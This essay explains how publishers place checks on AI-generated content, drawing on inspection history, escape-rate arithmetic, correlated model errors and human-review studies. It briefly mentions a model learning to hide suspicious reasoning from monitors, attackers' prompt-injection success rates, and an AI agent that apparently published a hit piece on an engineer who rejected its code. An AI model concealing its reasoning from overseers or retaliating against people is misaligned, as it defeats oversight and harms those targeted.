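# Late-stage review and process-embedded checks for harmful AI-generated content

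## The stages of production and where a check can sit

Generative AI systems produce text, pictures, sound and video, some of which is harmful or false. Anyone who publishes this material needs a way to keep the bad items from an audience. One way is late-stage review, a decision to approve, change or block a finished item before its release. Another is a process-embedded check, which is a check or constraint applied before the item is finished. For example, a newspaper editor who reads the final page the night before printing does late-stage review, while a house rule that reporters must record their interviews is a process-embedded check.

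Long before AI could generate text, factory engineers argued over whether to inspect finished products or build checks into the production process. The debate has returned because one AI system can produce articles faster than any editor can read them, and because checks can now be placed inside the generator itself.

### Ten stages of one article

Suppose a regional news site uses an AI system to make an illustrated article about a town council's vote to close a swimming pool. The article will contain a quotation from a councillor who voted for closure, and a picture. Its production runs like this:

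training data → model training → request → plan → sources → generation → finished draft → approval → publication → correction

A developer gathers text and images and trains a model on them, perhaps a year before an editor requests an article about the pool. The system then plans what the article will cover, whom it will quote and what the picture will show, and collects sources such as the council's minutes and a recording of the meeting. It generates the text and image from the plan and sources. No one can review the whole article until this draft is finished. Someone then approves it, and the site publishes it and corrects any mistakes readers find.

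Checks can be placed at almost any stage of production. The developer can remove violent images from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests. A filter can block a forbidden request. The editor can read the plan and strike out the portrait of the councillor, and a program can compare each quotation with the recording as the text is generated. These are all process-embedded checks. Late-stage review includes reading the finished draft before publication, or running it through a classifier, which is a model that labels a request or an output as allowed or not allowed. Only a check's position determines its category, so the same filter is process-embedded if it runs on each paragraph as it appears and late-stage if it runs once on the complete text. Correction is neither, because the article has already reached its readers.

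Both programs and people can check for harmful content early or late in production. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards for policymakers, lists several points where monitoring can operate: the user's input, the model's internal computations, the intermediate reasoning that some systems write out before they answer, and the output. A program can monitor any of these, including the output. People can check early when they use an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and acts through tools such as email. Some developers now require users to confirm an agent's plan before it does anything.

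Newsroom rules vary in the same way. At ProPublica, the American investigative newsroom, people check both the AI-generated material and the work that results. Journalists treat the material as unverified and check its facts independently, and staff must also review any work that involved AI. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), a model text from an American journalism institute, allows for chatbots whose answers reach readers without prior human review. For those it relies on built-in safeguards, verified material and regular monitoring by the editorial team.

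In the technical literature, Bengio and colleagues group safeguards differently, dividing them by stage of the model's life into training, deployment and monitoring after deployment. Their deployment group includes both filters on requests, which act before the pool article exists, and filters on outputs, which act once there is something to read, so "deployment safeguard" does not mean the same thing as "late-stage review".

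### Preventing, detecting and repairing

A check at any stage can prevent a fault, detect it or repair it. The news site's software prevents invented quotations if it can insert only quotations copied from the recording. If it instead lets the model write freely and then marks every quotation that does not match the recording, it detects them. Somebody still has to repair the draft by correcting each marked quotation or cutting the passage. Blocking the article protects readers, but the draft remains faulty and the site has nothing to publish.

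People often think a check does more of these jobs than it does. DevelopSense's *You Can't Inspect Quality Into a Product* (2025), an essay on software testing, compares testing to medical diagnosis, because finding a tumour does not cure the patient. Testing reveals problems, but the product improves only when someone redesigns or fixes it. The essay defends testing, since nobody can fix a problem they have not found.

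Repair can also mean mending either the item or the process that made it. The statistician W. Edwards Deming gave an example in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975). Operators in a small shoe factory were losing much of their time to rethreading their sewing machines. The owner blamed inexperience and carelessness, but every operator on every machine had the same trouble, and a few tests traced it to cheap thread. Rethreading fixed one stoppage at a time, and the trouble ended when the factory switched to better thread. In the pool article, correcting the quotation is like rethreading a machine, and making the system work from the recording is like switching to better thread.

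With AI, using a detector to improve the process can make the detector less reliable. Developers can monitor a model's written-out reasoning for signs that it is about to produce something harmful. Bengio and colleagues warn that if developers train the model on the results of this monitoring, it may learn to conceal the suspicious steps and still produce the bad output.

### Terms for measuring a check

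Six terms are enough to describe how well a check works. In the table, the news site makes 1,000 drafts, 20 of which are harmful. A check flags 50 of the drafts, and 15 of those are harmful.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | An item that would injure or wrong someone, or mislead its audience about the facts, if released | A draft with a quotation the councillor never gave |
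| Prevalence | The share of harmful items among all the items that reach a check | 20 of 1,000 drafts, or 2% |
| Recall | The share of harmful items reaching a check that the check catches | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| False alarm rate | The share of acceptable items that a check wrongly flags | 35 of 980, or about 3.6% |
| Precision | The share of flagged items that are in fact harmful | 15 of 50, or 30% |
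| Escape | A harmful item that passes every check and reaches its audience | Any of the 5 missed drafts, if no other check stops it before readers see it |

A vendor could truthfully advertise that this check catches three quarters of harmful drafts, even though the editor who handles its alerts would find seven in ten of them mistaken. A publisher therefore learns little from a single accuracy figure for a filter or a reviewer.

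All of these numbers depend on what the publisher counts as harmful. A photograph of an open wound is appropriate in a surgical textbook but not on a children's page. Recall is also harder to measure than precision, because precision only requires someone to review the 50 flagged drafts, while recall requires someone to find the 5 harmful drafts among the 950 that the check passed.

### Harm in the item and harm that depends on outside facts

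A reviewer or a classifier can recognise some harms, such as gore in a picture or a slur in the text, from the article alone, though whether to publish the material may still depend on context. An invented quotation, however, looks just like a real one. It is harmful because the person quoted never said it, and checking that requires information from outside the article.

On 13 February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about an AI agent that had apparently put out a hit piece on an engineer, Scott Shambaugh, who had rejected its code. The story attributed several quotations to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. Futurism reported that Shambaugh pointed out the false quotations once the story was online. The site took the story down two days after publication, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes*. In Ars Technica's *Editor's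 Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the episode "a serious failure of our standards" and wrote that it violated the site's written policy on AI. The quotations were an escape in the strict sense, and Shambaugh was the only reader who could tell they were false without looking anything up.

The same is true of likeness. A generated portrait of the councillor contains the same pixels whether or not the councillor agreed to it; the consent is recorded in a letter or a signed form. Intimate images combine both kinds of harm, because a classifier can recognise nudity but not missing consent. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of a 2026 international review of AI risks, lists the non-consensual generation of intimate content among the misuses that researchers particularly stress. A publisher who checks only the picture must either ban all nudity or leave the question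 of consent open.

A check for this kind of harm needs access to the outside record as well as the item. Someone gathering sources has the recording of the council meeting, but a reviewer at the approval stage has it only if somebody passed it along with the draft or the reviewer looks for it.

### Two production lines, one inside the other

The ten stages cover two processes. The first makes a model and ends when the developer decides to release it. The second is repeated thousands of times, each time using the model to make an article and ending when that article is published. Testing a finished model before release is therefore late-stage review of the model, but an upstream check on the pool article, which nobody has requested yet.

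In manufacturing, a supplier's finished part is the buyer's raw material. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), on Michel Baudin's blog, describes what happens when a defective part enters a buyer's plant. If the plant misses the defect on arrival and finds it at assembly, the assembly work is disrupted. If the defect shows up only at the final test, workers may have to take the whole product apart, and if the product reaches the market, it may hurt a customer. For the buyer, the supplier's last inspection is the first of several chances to find the fault, and usually the cheapest.

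The results of late-stage review of a model can change how developers handle each item it generates. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each tested new models before release and could not rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons. The three companies therefore released them with stronger protections, including tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers increasingly deploy safety-trained models with input filters, output filters and other monitors, although attackers still get past the safeguards at a high rate.

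The comparison with car parts is limited because a buyer can measure the actual part that will go into the car, while people who test a model before release can only try sample requests, which will not include the request for the pool article. A fault they miss can recur in any number of articles.

The nesting can go a level deeper. Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot for background on the pool and works the answer into a story. The chatbot company's output filter is late-stage review for the company, but for the newsroom it is a check on a source. Under ProPublica's rule about unverified source material, the newsroom should treat the answer as a tip, however polished it looks.

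### Dodge and Deming on inspection

The argument for building checks into production usually goes back to a sentence by the American statistician Harold F. Dodge: "You can not inspect quality into a product." Deming quoted it in *Out of the Crisis*, in a passage reproduced in Hunter's *Inspection is too late*, and explained that the quality, good or bad, is already in the product by the time of inspection. Many people credit the line to Deming, although he named Dodge as its source. Dodge did not oppose inspection, and had helped to invent acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects a random sample from a batch to decide whether to take the whole batch.

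The idea is the third of Deming's fourteen points for managers. In the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, it begins "Cease dependence on inspection to achieve quality". Deming urged managers to remove the need for mass inspection by building quality in from the start, reasoning that most faults come from the system, meaning such things as design, materials, machine settings and training. The 1975 paper attributed roughly 85% of trouble to the system and 15% to causes specific to one worker or machine. Deming offered these figures only as an indication from experience, but if they are anywhere near right, sorting the output leaves most of the causes of defects in place.

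Deming told managers to end their dependence on inspection, but he did not tell them to dismiss their inspectors. In 1975 he made fun of a company that had "reduced" its defects by eliminating eight inspectors out of ten. That works, he wrote, "until the defectives start coming back with claims attached." He also accepted that even the most careful manufacturer will occasionally let a defective item out. UMass Lowell's *J. Edwards Deming's contributions* gives another wording of the third point, in which managers should understand that inspection is for improving processes and reducing cost. Hunter also finds inspection useful for gathering data, which can show that a process has gone wrong or whether an attempt to improve it has worked.

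Deming accepted inspection of every item in some cases, such as where safety was at stake, as Curious Cat notes, or where nobody knew how to make a product reliably. *Deming's Point 3 of 14* (2012), on Michel Baudin's blog, cites Deming's example of integrated circuits, where the maker has to sort the good from the bad, and adds that even the best car manufacturers test every engine before it goes to assembly. Deming also gave a rule for choosing between full inspection and none, which weighs the cost of inspecting a piece against the cost of letting a defective one through. Papadakis, a specialist in inspection technology, applied the rule to several manufacturing cases in 1985. Deming hoped that better processes would eventually let a factory stop inspecting everything. This had not happened in several of Papadakis's cases after a long period, and Papadakis concluded that full inspection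 would remain necessary indefinitely.

AI generators look more like Deming's integrated circuits than like a mature car part. Bengio and colleagues found that developers still have difficulty specifying the behaviour they want precisely enough for models to follow it across all their uses. By Deming's standard, that is a reason to keep inspecting the output while working on the process. Unlike the shoe factory, AI developers also have to deal with some users who try to make the system fail. According to developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025, attackers who used prompt injection, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

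## How the placement of checks determines what gets through

Most publishers use more than one check, so the number of harmful items that get through depends on how the checks combine. Two checks that each catch most harmful items may together let almost nothing through, or the second may catch very little that the first missed. Simple arithmetic distinguishes these cases and shows what a publisher gains by moving a check from the end of production to an earlier stage.

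### The escape formula

Let p be the prevalence of harmful items, and let r₁, r₂, … rₙ be the recall of n checks that every item must pass. The first check misses a share 1 − r₁ of the harmful items, the next misses a share 1 − r₂ of what remains, and so on. Suppose the misses are independent, meaning that a harmful item that got past one check is no more likely than any other harmful item to get past the next. Then:

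escape rate = p(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ)

The escape rate is the share of all items that are harmful and reach the audience anyway.

Suppose the news site makes 10,000 drafts, 200 of them harmful, and an editor reviews each finished draft with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate. The editor catches 160 harmful drafts and misses 40. The editor also flags 490 of the 9,800 acceptable drafts, so only 160 of the 650 flags are correct, a precision of about 25%.

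Now the site adds an earlier check that removes 70% of the harmful drafts and none of the good ones. Only 60 harmful drafts reach the editor. If the editor still catches 80% of them, or 48, the other 12 get through, which matches the formula (0.02 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.0012, or 12 in 10,000).

However, the editor's job has become more tedious. There are still 490 false alarms but only 48 real catches, so precision falls to about 9%. A manager who judged the editor by precision would think the reviewing had got worse, even though the editor is performing as before. Recall may also fall below the assumed 80%, since people tend to miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

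### Why a second check often catches less than the first

Independence is a strong assumption. The faults that get past one check are often the subtle ones, which are also harder for the next check to catch. To allow for this, replace each later recall with a conditional recall, the share a check catches of the harmful items that all the earlier checks missed. If c₂ is the conditional recall of the second check, and so on, the formula becomes:

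escape rate = p(1 − r₁)(1 − c₂)…(1 − cₙ)

This version is true whether or not the misses are independent. If the editor's conditional recall is 50% instead of 80%, 30 harmful drafts escape instead of 12.

An editor's recall can fall from 80% to 50% without the editor becoming any less careful. Suppose that 140 of 200 harmful drafts are obvious and 60 are subtle, and that the editor working alone catches 130 of the obvious ones and 30 of the subtle ones. If an early check removes all 140 obvious drafts, the editor sees only the 60 subtle ones and still catches 30. The editor would have caught 130 of the obvious drafts anyway, so the early check's incremental catch, meaning what it catches that the other checks would have missed, is only 10. If the two checks' misses had been independent, it would have been 28.

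The order of the two checks doesn't change these totals, because a draft escapes only if both checks miss it. Moving a check earlier without changing what it can catch may save work, but it won't stop any more harmful drafts. An early check reduces escapes when its timing helps, for example because the recording of the council meeting is still at hand or a fault has not yet spread to other articles.

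Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculated how quickly overlapping misses add up when software releases a language model's answer only if several checks all accept it. Han gives each wrong answer its own probability α of passing a check. The share of wrong answers that survive k checks is then the average of αᵏ. This is larger than the kth power of the average α, because the wrong answers that survive earlier checks tend to be the ones most likely to pass the next.

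In one of Han's examples, checks catch 70% of errors on average, and two checks' verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. The table applies those values to the news site's 200 harmful drafts.

| Number of checks | Share of remaining harmful drafts caught by the last check | Harmful drafts left | Harmful drafts left if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60 | 60 |
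| 2 | 49% | 31 | 18 |
| 3 | 38% | 19 | 5 |
| 4 | 31% | 13 | 2 |
| 5 | 26% | 10 | 0.5 |

After five checks, about twenty times as many harmful drafts remain as the independence formula predicts. After ten, Han estimates that roughly 3,000 times as many remain. These numbers come from a mathematical model and synthetic data, on the assumption that all the checks share the same weaknesses. A chain of very different checks should let fewer harmful drafts through.

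Adding checks of the same kind eventually stops helping. If 10 of the 200 harmful drafts contain a fault that these checks can never detect, those 10 will get through however many checks the site runs. Extra checks can also do harm, because each one rejects some good drafts. Han shows that if good items that almost always pass are rarer than bad items that almost always pass, each extra check beyond a certain point increases the proportion of bad items among those released.

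### One invented source in forty articles

So far each harmful draft has had its own fault, but an AI system can also repeat the same fault in many drafts. Suppose the news site's system invents a national survey of swimming pools and cites it in 40 articles. The site could check the survey once, before the system writes anything, or check each finished article separately. Assume either check has 80% recall.

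On average, 8 of the 40 bad articles get through either way, but the risks differ. If the site checks the survey once, there is an 80% chance that none get through and a 20% chance that all 40 do. If it checks each article separately and the misses are independent, the chance of catching all 40 is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. Usually, between 5 and 11 get through, and there is practically no chance that all 40 do.

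A site that could tolerate eight corrections but not forty might prefer the separate checks. If even one false article would be a disaster, the single early check is better, and it takes far less work.

Separate checks become much more effective if the editor acts on the results. Suppose the editor reviews the articles one at a time and bans the survey after catching it once. On average, only 0.25 articles (0.2 ÷ 0.8) get through before that first catch. The editor has fixed the process as well as the article, as Deming's shoe factory did when it bought better thread.

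But one reviewer's forty verdicts may not be independent. An editor who finds the survey convincing in the first article will probably find it convincing in the rest. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) describes a similar problem in GRPO, an AI training method in which a model writes a group of answers to the same prompt and a verifier marks each one. The study found that a single verifier's errors within a group were related, and suggested that whole groups may come out right or wrong together. It could not rule out another explanation, that some prompts are harder than others. A majority vote among more verifiers would not remove the dependence within a group. If the editor's verdicts were completely dependent, forty separate checks would carry the same all-or-nothing risk as one check of the survey, at forty times the effort.

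### Where to put inspectors on a production line

Since the 1960s, operations researchers have studied where to place checks, using factories as their example. A product passes through several stages, each of which may introduce a defect, and the manufacturer can put an inspection station after any of them. The researchers try to find the cheapest arrangement of stations.

Lindsay and Bishop published an early solution in *Allocation of Screening Inspection Effort* (1964). They showed that the cheapest plan is always at an extreme of the possible inspection levels, so the manufacturer can ignore the levels in between. In *The Analysis of a Simple Class of Multistage Inspection Plans* (1966), White similarly showed that, under certain conditions, the best plan is to inspect either the whole batch or none of it at each stage. This is because costs in these models rise in proportion to the number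 of items inspected, so if it pays to inspect one more item, it pays to inspect them all. Deming's rule also chooses between full inspection and none.

White's *Shortest Route Models for the Allocation of Inspection Effort* (1969) then treated the problem as a search for the shortest route. Each possible inspection station is a point on a map, and the distance from one point to another is the cost of inspecting at the second when the previous inspection was at the first. The cheapest route from the start of the line to the end passes through the stations where inspection should take place.

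Trippi (1968), in *A Computer-Based Model for Inspection Planning*, a master's thesis supervised by White, set out the calculation in full. The inputs for each stage are the chances of a repairable and an unrepairable defect, and the costs of processing, inspecting, repairing and scrapping an item. The manufacturer also needs to know the cost of selling a defective item. The aim is to minimise the expected value of this sum:

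total cost = inspection + repair + scrapped items and the work wasted on them + defective items sold

In Trippi's main example, a batch of 1,000 items goes through 48 identical stages. Each stage has a 2% chance of ruining an item and a 5% chance of causing a repairable defect, and each defective item sold costs $20. With no inspection, the batch costs $19,386 in quality-related losses. Inspecting only at the end reduces this to $4,548. The best plan has four inspection stations, spaced almost evenly with one at the end, and costs $3,580. Final inspection alone achieves about 94% of the possible saving. Moving the other three stations a few stages changes the total cost by less than 0.1%.

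The best plan was quite different when Trippi made each stage more expensive than the last. It had 18 stations, most of them in the second half of the line, because a ruined item that stayed on the line wasted increasingly expensive work.

Trippi also worked out when final inspection alone is best. Assume that defective sales are costly enough to justify a final inspection, and consider adding one more station at some earlier stage R. Final inspection alone is cheaper than this if, for every possible R:

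extra inspection cost + repairs wasted on items ruined after R > items ruined by stage R × saving per item from scrapping it at R

The saving per item is the cost of the remaining processing, adjusted for any difference in what the manufacturer pays or receives for scrap. The condition compares final inspection with plans that add just one station. To rule out plans that add several stations, Trippi had to assume that total cost follows a smooth U-shape as stations are added. The computer runs suggested this but did not prove it.

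Finishing an AI draft often takes few resources, so completing a faulty one wastes little. In Trippi's model, that favours checking only the finished item. There is more reason to check early when a video takes hours to render or a human reporter will spend a day improving an article.

But Trippi's model assumes that inspectors never miss a defect, so a final inspection would catch everything before it reached a customer, and earlier inspections can only save money. White's 1969 model also treats defects at different stages as independent, which would not be true of an invented survey that affects the plan, the text and the headline. The early models are therefore useful for estimating the cost of wasted work, but of little use for estimating how many defects get through.

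Later researchers allowed for inspectors' mistakes. Of the 58 papers on inspection that Mandroli, Shrivastava and Ding classified in *A survey of inspection strategy and sensor distribution studies* (2006), 32 treated inspectors as error-free and 19 allowed for both missed defects and false alarms. Eppen and Hurst's *Optimal Location of Inspection Stations in a Multistage Production Process* (1974) gave a method for placing stations when inspection is imperfect. Ballou and Pazer found in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy* (1982) that, under certain conditions, inspectors' error rates strongly affect how many stations are needed and where they should go. Whether an inspector's performance was steady or erratic made little difference. Ballou and Pazer measured cost per good item accepted by the customer. This measure would also suit a publisher, since a rejected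 article costs money but reaches no readers.

Early checks also reduce the work repeated when faulty items are sent back. Raviv (2012), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Maximizing the Expected Profit*, studied production lines on which a faulty item returns to the point just after the previous inspection and repeats the stages that follow. Suppose an AI system writes an article in ten steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time. If the only check is at the end and every failure means starting again, Raviv's formula gives an average of about 16.7 steps per good article. With a perfect check after every step, the average is about 10.5. Checking every step therefore saves about six steps per article, which is worthwhile only if the extra checking costs less than those steps.

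Some faults also become impractical or impossible to check for later. Raviv's example is a circuit board that is impractical to test once it is inside a laptop. A publisher has the same problem if nobody keeps the recording of an interview.

These models need a lot of data. Chevalier and Wein (1997), in *Inspection for Circuit Board Assembly*, tried to find the best inspection plan for a Hewlett-Packard factory that tested individual components, then the working board, and finally the whole product. The later tests could catch subtler faults but made it harder to find what caused them. Although they collected a great deal of data, Chevalier and Wein could not estimate the inputs well enough to calculate the best plan. They put together a simpler one, which their limited results suggested was much better than the factory's old policy. A publisher would probably find the inputs even harder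 to estimate, because they would include the cost of a false quotation.

### Whether faults cost more to fix when found late

Trippi assumed that a repair costs the same wherever the inspector finds the fault, but noted that the best plan would tend to have more stations if repairs became more expensive later in the line. Many software engineers believe that delay makes repairs far more expensive. Boehm and Basili put this first in their 2001 *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, writing that finding and fixing a problem after delivery is "often 100 times more expensive" than doing so during requirements and design, though they put the ratio closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. *An Ounce of Prevention* (2001), an essay on software practice, cites an estimate by Boehm and Papaccio that errors in a system's requirements could cost 50 to 200 times as much to correct once the software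 was in use.

In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested the claim that problems take more effort to fix in later phases. Across 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, they found that delay did not consistently or substantially increase the effort required. Nearly every citation they traced for the claim led back to Boehm's 1981 book or related work. The book's figures came from large systems at four companies in the 1970s, when programmers still used punch cards, and the original data points are no longer available.

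Other evidence is mixed. Menzies and colleagues mention NASA data on some noncritical defects that took an average of 1.2 hours to fix early in a project and 1.5 hours to fix late in one. But they also mention engineers at Toshiba and IBM who reported late-to-early ratios of 137 to 1 and 117 to 1 on large projects, again without data anyone could check.

The 2016 study also has a limitation, which its authors disclose. All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, a development method promoted by the employer of two of the authors. Menzies and colleagues argue that the method mainly helps teams record their work and could not by itself have eliminated a large effect of delay. Still, teams that log their defects so carefully may not be typical. The study is good evidence that the 100-to-1 ratio is not a general law, but it doesn't show that delay always makes little difference.

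For a publisher, the effort of fixing an error is only part of the harm from finding it late. An editor can correct a false quotation on a website in a minute, whether or not the article is already public. But if readers have already seen the quotation, the correction may not undo the injury to the person misquoted. Menzies and colleagues measured the effort needed to fix problems, so their result doesn't cover this kind of harm.

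Repairs can take more work when a fault spreads. Removing the invented survey from the plan takes one edit, while removing it from the published articles takes forty. The extra work comes from the number of copies, so a fault confined to one article may be no harder to fix next week than today.

### When one AI model checks another

Several studies suggest that when a publisher has one company's model review the work of another company's model, the check is less independent than it seems.

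*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models, when two models both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

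Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. Using a more accurate model as a checker may therefore reduce total misses but make the remaining ones overlap more with the generator's mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also had one model mark the answers of others. The marking model overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it could not recognise a correct answer to a question it had got wrong.

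Newer models show the same pattern. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Not every shared error came from a shared misconception, because a few of the hardest questions depended on a document the models did not have or on a very recent court ruling. The models' answers grouped by ability more than by company. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

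Two studies of numerical answers also found shared errors, although their headline figures probably overstate how similar the models are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. Part of the correlation arises because a surprising outcome makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

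*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. The average correlation was 0.83, but a few extreme questions inflated it, and more robust methods gave about 0.65. When the researchers asked the same model repeatedly, its answers varied independently around a shared error. Averaging many answers would remove the random variation but not the shared error.

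All these studies asked models to answer questions, not to check someone else's answers, and a model might spot a mistake in a finished article that it would have made itself. Han cites a 2025 study by Tsui in which 14 open models left an average of 64.5% of their own errors in place when checking their own work, but caught the same errors when they were presented as coming from elsewhere. That is encouraging for a publisher who uses a separate checker. However, Han also cites a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models from seven families acted as judges and together provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

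A publisher should therefore test a checker on mistakes made by the system it will check, as Han recommends. A checker that catches 80% of the errors in a varied collection may catch only 50% of those made by the system it checks. It would then miss 100 of the news site's 200 harmful drafts instead of the expected 40.

Han's main practical advice is to make the checks differ from one another, by changing the model family, the medium or the source of evidence. The studies of shared errors suggest that switching to another company's model may not be enough, so a different source of evidence looks more promising. For example, a program that searches the council's transcript for the exact words attributed to a councillor will reject an invented quotation however plausible it sounds. It will still make mistakes, but from other causes, such as errors in the transcript.

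## What approval of the finished item catches and misses

A program that searches a council transcript checks one narrow aspect of an article. Someone still has to decide whether the whole article is fit to publish, and publishers often leave that decision to a final human reviewer.

### How an approval works

An approval process needs a rule for which finished items go to the reviewer. The news site might send its editor every draft, or only those that name a living person or that a classifier has flagged. Each draft sent takes up the editor's time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in New York whose software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that nobody answered. The staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the rest added to the work of reviewing.

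The editor then opens a draft. The screen may show only the text and picture, or it may also show the plan, the meeting recording and the reason a classifier raised a flag.

What an editor can check depends largely on the time allowed. In a test described in *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, the fastest human reader took 25.1 seconds to look for errors in a radiology report. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, reports that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* notes that senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day. A hundred items would take about 42 minutes at the first pace and seven and a half hours at the second. In 25 seconds, an editor can notice that a sentence looks odd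 but can't go back to the recording of the appointment.

The editor then approves the draft, corrects it, sends it back, refuses it or passes it to someone senior. Approving takes one click, which is less work than any other option. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effect of such a difference. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The instructions attributed the figures to an AI, but the researchers had prepared them and planted the errors. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to enter the right ones. The second group made fewer corrections, but their overall accuracy was no worse because they also "corrected" fewer figures that were already right. A missed error matters more to a publisher than an unnecessary correction, because the error reaches readers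 and the correction only wastes a few minutes.

The consequences of the decision also fall on different people. If the editor holds the pool article, the site loses readers that afternoon and the queue grows, but if a false quotation gets through, the councillor suffers, perhaps days later. Checking can even take more time than the generator saved. Researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors and concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI drafts than they would have spent writing the replies (Dartmouth, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, 2026).

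### What only the finished item shows

Some faults appear only when the parts of an item are combined. Suppose an article has a true headline, "Councillor hid pool repair bill", and a picture of a different councillor beside the pool, which would be harmless in another article. A filter that checks the headline and the picture separately will pass both, but together they imply that the wrong councillor hid the bill.

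A reviewer can also catch faults that nobody foresaw. If a child drowns at the pool just before a cheerful article about its last summer is published, the article may become cruel, even though the request and the plan were acceptable when the editor wrote them. Earlier checks mostly enforce rules set in advance, whereas a person reading the finished article can object to anything.

Reviewers are fairly good at finding faults in a finished item when faults are common and they know roughly what to look for. In the radiology test of 200 reports with planted errors, senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. *For the record* cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes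 an audit of 50 AI-drafted notes, one of which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false entry, but the least experienced left it in.

Reviewers can still miss things they don't expect. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists missed it. An editor working through a checklist of libel risks may likewise overlook something strange that isn't on it.

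### What the finished item cannot show

A reference to a nonexistent study can look exactly like a real one. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, measured how often such references get past reviewers. They extracted 111 million references from 2.5 million scientific papers and searched for each title in bibliographic databases. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers used the failure rate from before the spread of AI writing tools as a baseline and counted only the excess as invented.

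An estimated 78.8% of non-existent references pass moderation at arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them. Zhao and colleagues also found the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the non-existent references were still there after editing and peer review.

ArXiv's moderators do not set out to audit reference lists, so the first figure measures a review meant to find other problems. Even so, the manuscripts they rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in those they accepted, presumably because careless papers have several faults. But most affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, so readers had little reason to suspect them. A title search finds invented references that expert readers miss, and it would be just as easy to run before the author wrote the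 paper.

Omissions are harder still to catch, because the reviewer has to notice something that is not on the page. The audit of emergency notes found six omissions and one invention. Not all of the omissions mattered. When the six physicians wrote the same notes by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, which suggests that they considered those details minor. An editor who was not at the council meeting cannot judge what matters in the same way, and will not notice if the draft leaves out the opposition's argument.

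To cover these gaps in the pool article, the site would have to send the editor the time of each quotation in the recording, a copy of any survey cited, the licence for the picture and a list of everyone who spoke. Even then, the editor would have to understand these records. Beck's participants had the source table on the same screen as the figure they were checking. They caught 82% of the errors where a digit was wrong and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the rules for what counted as an emission.

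### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches of baggage X-rays, mammograms and road scenes.

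Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, offers two possible explanations. People might become less able to tell targets from everything else, or they might demand more evidence before saying yes. The theory measures these separately, as sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

d′ = z(recall) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(recall) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. The news site's editor, with 80% recall and a 5% false alarm rate, has a d′ of about 2.5 and a c of 0.4. Suppose the editor sees few bad drafts for a month and becomes more reluctant to flag drafts, and the false alarm rate falls to 1%. If d′ stays the same, c rises to about 1.1 and recall falls to 56%.

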